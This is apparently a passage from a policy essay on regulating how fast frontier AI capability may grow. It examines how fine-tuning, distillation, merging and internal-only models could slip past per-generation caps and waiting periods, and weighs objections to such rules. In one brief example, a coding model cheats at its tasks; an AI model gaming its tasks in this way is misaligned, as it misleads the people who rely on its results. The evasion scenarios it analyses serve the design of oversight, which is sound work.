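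The EU guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications add up. If five companies each made one of the changes in the table, and each change were measured against the version that company received, none would meet the one-third criterion. If the changes did add up, the second company would become the provider partly because of the first company's training. That might be unfair when the law assigns responsibility for documents and risk assessments. The unfairness matters less under a per-generation limit, which concerns how capable the model has become, regardless of who trained it.

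### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the hardest technique to cover with a single rule because developers use it for both urgent repairs and large improvements. Suppose a company discovers three weeks after a release that its model will explain how to make a chemical weapon if the user presents the request as fiction. A day of fine-tuning might fix this. If the limit allowed one generation every six months and the fixed version counted as a new one, the company would have to leave the dangerous version in use for another five months or withdraw the model.

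The law could exempt safety updates, but a regulator would then have to decide which updates qualified. Training a coding model not to cheat at its tasks makes it safer, and may also make it a better programmer. Lifland and colleagues propose a minimum share of computing power for safety work, which raises a similar problem. They would have auditors check that companies published the work, with limited exceptions, so that nobody had to separate safety from capability research. A company that wanted to release a safety update early could likewise publish its training code and data, or show them only to the regulator if they contained dangerous details.

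An allowance mostly removes the need for an exemption. A fix that restores refusals normally adds little or nothing to the model's capability, so the developer can release it immediately. If the developer has used its whole allowance and the fix adds a point, the regulator could permit the release and deduct the point from the next allowance.

The law should not exempt fine-tuning just because it uses little compute. A compute exemption would leave gains as large as the one in the *s1* experiments outside both the cap and the wait, so the developer has to test the updated model before release. A company that updates its model every day could run a short automated test on each update and a fuller one at set times. The short test should compare each version with the level at the start of the interval. Otherwise, each gain in a long series could be mistaken for noise.

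When another company fine-tunes a model, the original developer's clock should not be affected, because otherwise anyone who fine-tuned an open model could delay that developer's next release. The limit should still apply to the company that modifies the model, since the developer could otherwise avoid the limit by passing its model to a friendly company for improvement. The modifying company could inherit the baseline and start date of the original model.

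But inheritance would be harsh on companies that start from a weaker model. On Cursor's benchmark, Composer 2 scored about 25 points more than Kimi K2.5 but slightly less than GPT-5.4. A cap of 10 points above Kimi would have blocked Composer 2 even though a higher-scoring model was already available. If the purpose is to slow the most advanced AI, the cap should apply only to gains above the best model that has already completed a review, whichever company made it. Otherwise, the limit would mainly protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.

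### Distillation

When a developer distils a model, the teacher's regulatory status matters most. If the teacher has completed a full review and its waiting period, and the student is weaker in every area that concerns the regulator, there is little reason to make the student wait. The developer should still run a short check, because the student may have lost some of the teacher's refusals or do better than expected in one field. A smaller, cheaper copy of a reviewed model does not advance the frontier, so it should not count towards the per-generation limit.

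A student distilled from an unreleased teacher needs different treatment. Suppose a company's strongest reviewed model is at level 100 and its internal teacher is at 130. The company distils the teacher into a student at 118 and wants to release it under a cap of 10 points. The student is 12 points weaker than its teacher but 18 points stronger than the last reviewed model, so the company should not be able to release it yet. If the rule treated the teacher as the student's predecessor, the company could make any amount of progress on a secret model and then transfer it to a public one.

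The student could also teach another model, which could teach another. Successive students would normally get weaker, but a developer can counter this by keeping only the best of each teacher's outputs, or by improving each student with reinforcement learning before it becomes the next teacher. If each student ends up 4 points ahead of its teacher, the fifth student is 20 points ahead of the first teacher, although no single step is larger than 4 points.

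Such a chain is harder to trace than a series of fine-tuned versions. A student trained from random weights shares none of its teacher's weights, so an inspector can't link the two models by comparing weights. The EU's method of counting compute would not help much either, because it leaves out the teacher's training and so largely restarts the count with each student. The best solution is for every student to inherit its teacher's baseline and start date. If the first teacher was at level 100 when the interval began, the cap for every student in the chain would be 110 until the interval ended.

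Inheritance works only if the developer reports the teacher honestly. A company that distils its own models can keep the necessary records, but one that distilled a rival's model without permission would probably hide it. In such cases, a regulator would do better to compare the student's measured level with that of the best model on the market that has been reviewed, which doesn't require identifying the teacher.

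### Merging

A merged model can have parents with different dates. Suppose a company released one model in January and finished another in May, which it can't release for several more months. In June it merges them. If the older parent's date governed, the company could release the merged model as soon as the interval that began in January ended. It could even give the May model 99% of the weight in the average and the January model 1%, and so release what was practically the May model under the January date.

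A merged model should therefore take the date of its most recent parent. This can be too strict when that parent contributed very little, but the developer can avoid the delay by leaving it out. When a developer averages several checkpoints from a single training run, the merged model takes the date of the last checkpoint, so merging adds no further delay.

Any allowance the parent models have already used should also count against the merged model. If the May model is at level 110 and has used the full 10 points allowed above the January model, a merged version at 112 exceeds the cap by 2. Treating the May model as a new baseline would give the company another 10 points for an operation that takes almost no computing.

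Merging can also combine abilities without raising the best score in any of them. The levels in this table are invented.

| Model | Programming | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First parent | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Second parent | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Merged model | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The merged model is slightly worse than the better parent in each field, but it gains 1.4 in biology over the first parent and 1.4 in programming over the second. Some dangerous tasks may need both abilities. A regulator should therefore compare the merged model with each parent separately and give it a full review if its combination of abilities is new, even if the merger uses none of the allowance.

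### What would happen under the EU's lifecycle rule?

The EU's lifecycle rule is the simplest existing definition that lawmakers could borrow. Under that rule, a new generation would begin only with a new pre-training run. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series share a base, they would all belong to one generation.

The consequences would depend on how lawmakers wrote the cap. If it applied only between generations, OpenAI could have made all those improvements without using any allowance or waiting. If it covered the whole lifecycle, counting from the first release, OpenAI would have used up its allowance early and could not have improved the model further without pre-training a new one.

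Either version would give the pre-training run more weight than its effect on capability justifies. Under a lifetime cap, a developer could pre-train a small model from scratch, distil the old model into it and claim a new generation with a fresh allowance. The Commission might reject such a claim, but its guidelines don't settle whether a student model belongs to its teacher's lifecycle. Under a cap that applied only between generations, the developer would instead have an incentive to put off new pre-training for as long as it could.

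### Models used only inside a company

If the clock started at release, the limit would not cover models that companies never release. Suppose a company releases a model at level 100 in January and one at 110 in July, as the cap and interval allow. Between the two releases, it trains an internal model at 130 and uses it to design its next model. Its public models follow the rule, but the rule doesn't slow the research it does with the internal model.

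The published proposals mostly account for this problem. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues restrict using a model in research, whether or not the company has released it. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment too.

An internal clock could start when training ends, when staff first use the model or when outside evaluators receive it. The last date is the most useful, because a wait achieves little if nobody can test the model during it. It would also give the company a reason to hand the model over promptly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a role his earlier essay described as having employee-like access. At least one company therefore has evaluators who could receive a model this way.

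A regulator would need records that connect each version with its predecessors:

- the parents of each saved version and any teachers whose outputs the developer used
- the dates when training started and ended, and when evaluators received the model
- the training compute and a description of the data
- test results, with the settings and tools used
- the dates and purposes of the model's use in AI research
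- a working copy of the last reviewed model

Most of these records are routine for a company that already tracks its experiments, but the record of research use is difficult. Lifland and colleagues point out that auditors would need to be able to tell which interactions involve AI automating AI research. Many cases fall between an engineer asking a model to explain an error message, which probably doesn't count, and an engineer having it design and run a hundred training experiments, which probably does.

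The records could be most useful when a company disputes a model's date. If a company claimed that a model was an old one with only a safety fix, an inspector could check which data went into the latest training and run the model alongside the saved baseline.

### The case against a clock

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a pause on recursive self-improvement would be clear without an enforceable definition. Lorica asks whether the pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. This is a serious objection to any waiting period for research use, including Anthropic's. It is a weaker objection to a cap on capability, because the regulator measures the finished model and doesn't need to know how much AI helped to make it.

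Lorica thinks it is more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standards, but officials would still have to write the criteria, which nobody has agreed on yet.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a pause in AI development was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, would never agree to one. He also doubted that Anthropic's call for a pause in June 2026 was sincere. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic at that time supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

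Anthropic's later decision to wait alone weakens the charge of insincerity somewhat, but 14 days is a small sacrifice. The company also delayed its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial". If six weeks is a large sacrifice for one company, few competitors are likely to accept months of waiting voluntarily. This is a good argument for a law that covers all of them. It doesn't show that a slowdown is impossible, because a legal limit would not depend on Musk's agreement.

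A national law would not bind developers abroad. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but favours slowing down enough to develop it safely. Lifland and colleagues reply that a limit in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This reply is only partly convincing, since it applies to progress that depends on copying American work. A Chinese company that made its own advances would gain ground during every American waiting period. Lifland and colleagues also want an international agreement to replace domestic limits as early as possible.

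A waiting period also doesn't make a model safer unless somebody uses the time. Lifland and colleagues call limits on time, compute and capability imperfect proxies for risk. Ideally, they would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors estimating each company's risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could then move faster, while one with a dangerous model would have to stop even if its waiting period had ended. But they acknowledge that such assessments are subjective and leave more room for government incompetence or malice. A fixed interval tracks risk less closely but is harder to manipulate.

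Two further objections come from the worked examples, not from published critics. One is that companies might treat the cap as a target. A company allowed to gain 10 points every six months might plan its research to gain exactly 10 and keep any surplus internal until the next release. Applying the cap to internal models would remove most of the benefit of hoarding, but a company could still save up ideas and data it had not yet used in training.

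The other objection is that fixed periods allow sudden jumps at the boundary. Suppose a developer keeps its model at level 100 from January, then updates it to 110 on 30 June. On 1 July it registers the same model as a new generation, and on 2 July it uses the new allowance to reach 120. The model has gained 20 points in two days without breaking the rule.

A rolling cap would prevent this. On any date, a company's best model could be at most 10 points above its best model six months earlier. The update of 30 June would still be lawful, but the company would have to wait until the end of December for the next 10 points. The SAFE AI Act draft's phrase "rate of growth in capabilities" would fit such a rule well. Renaming a model, splitting an update or distilling one model into another would make no difference, because the cap would apply whether or not a model was new.

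However, a rolling cap would depend entirely on the capability scale. Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for the same Kimi model on one benchmark differed by about 8 points. If the capability scale had similar errors, they would take up most of a 10-point allowance. A developer would also have an incentive to get a high score for the old model and a low one for the new, so the regulator should test both under the same conditions. Regulators would also need separate caps for the most dangerous abilities, because a single index can hide a large gain in one field, such as hacking, behind small changes elsewhere.

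A rolling cap would also leave no pause for testing, because a company could improve its model slightly every day. Regulators could add a short wait before each large increase, but they would then have to define "large" and choose which earlier version to measure the increase from.
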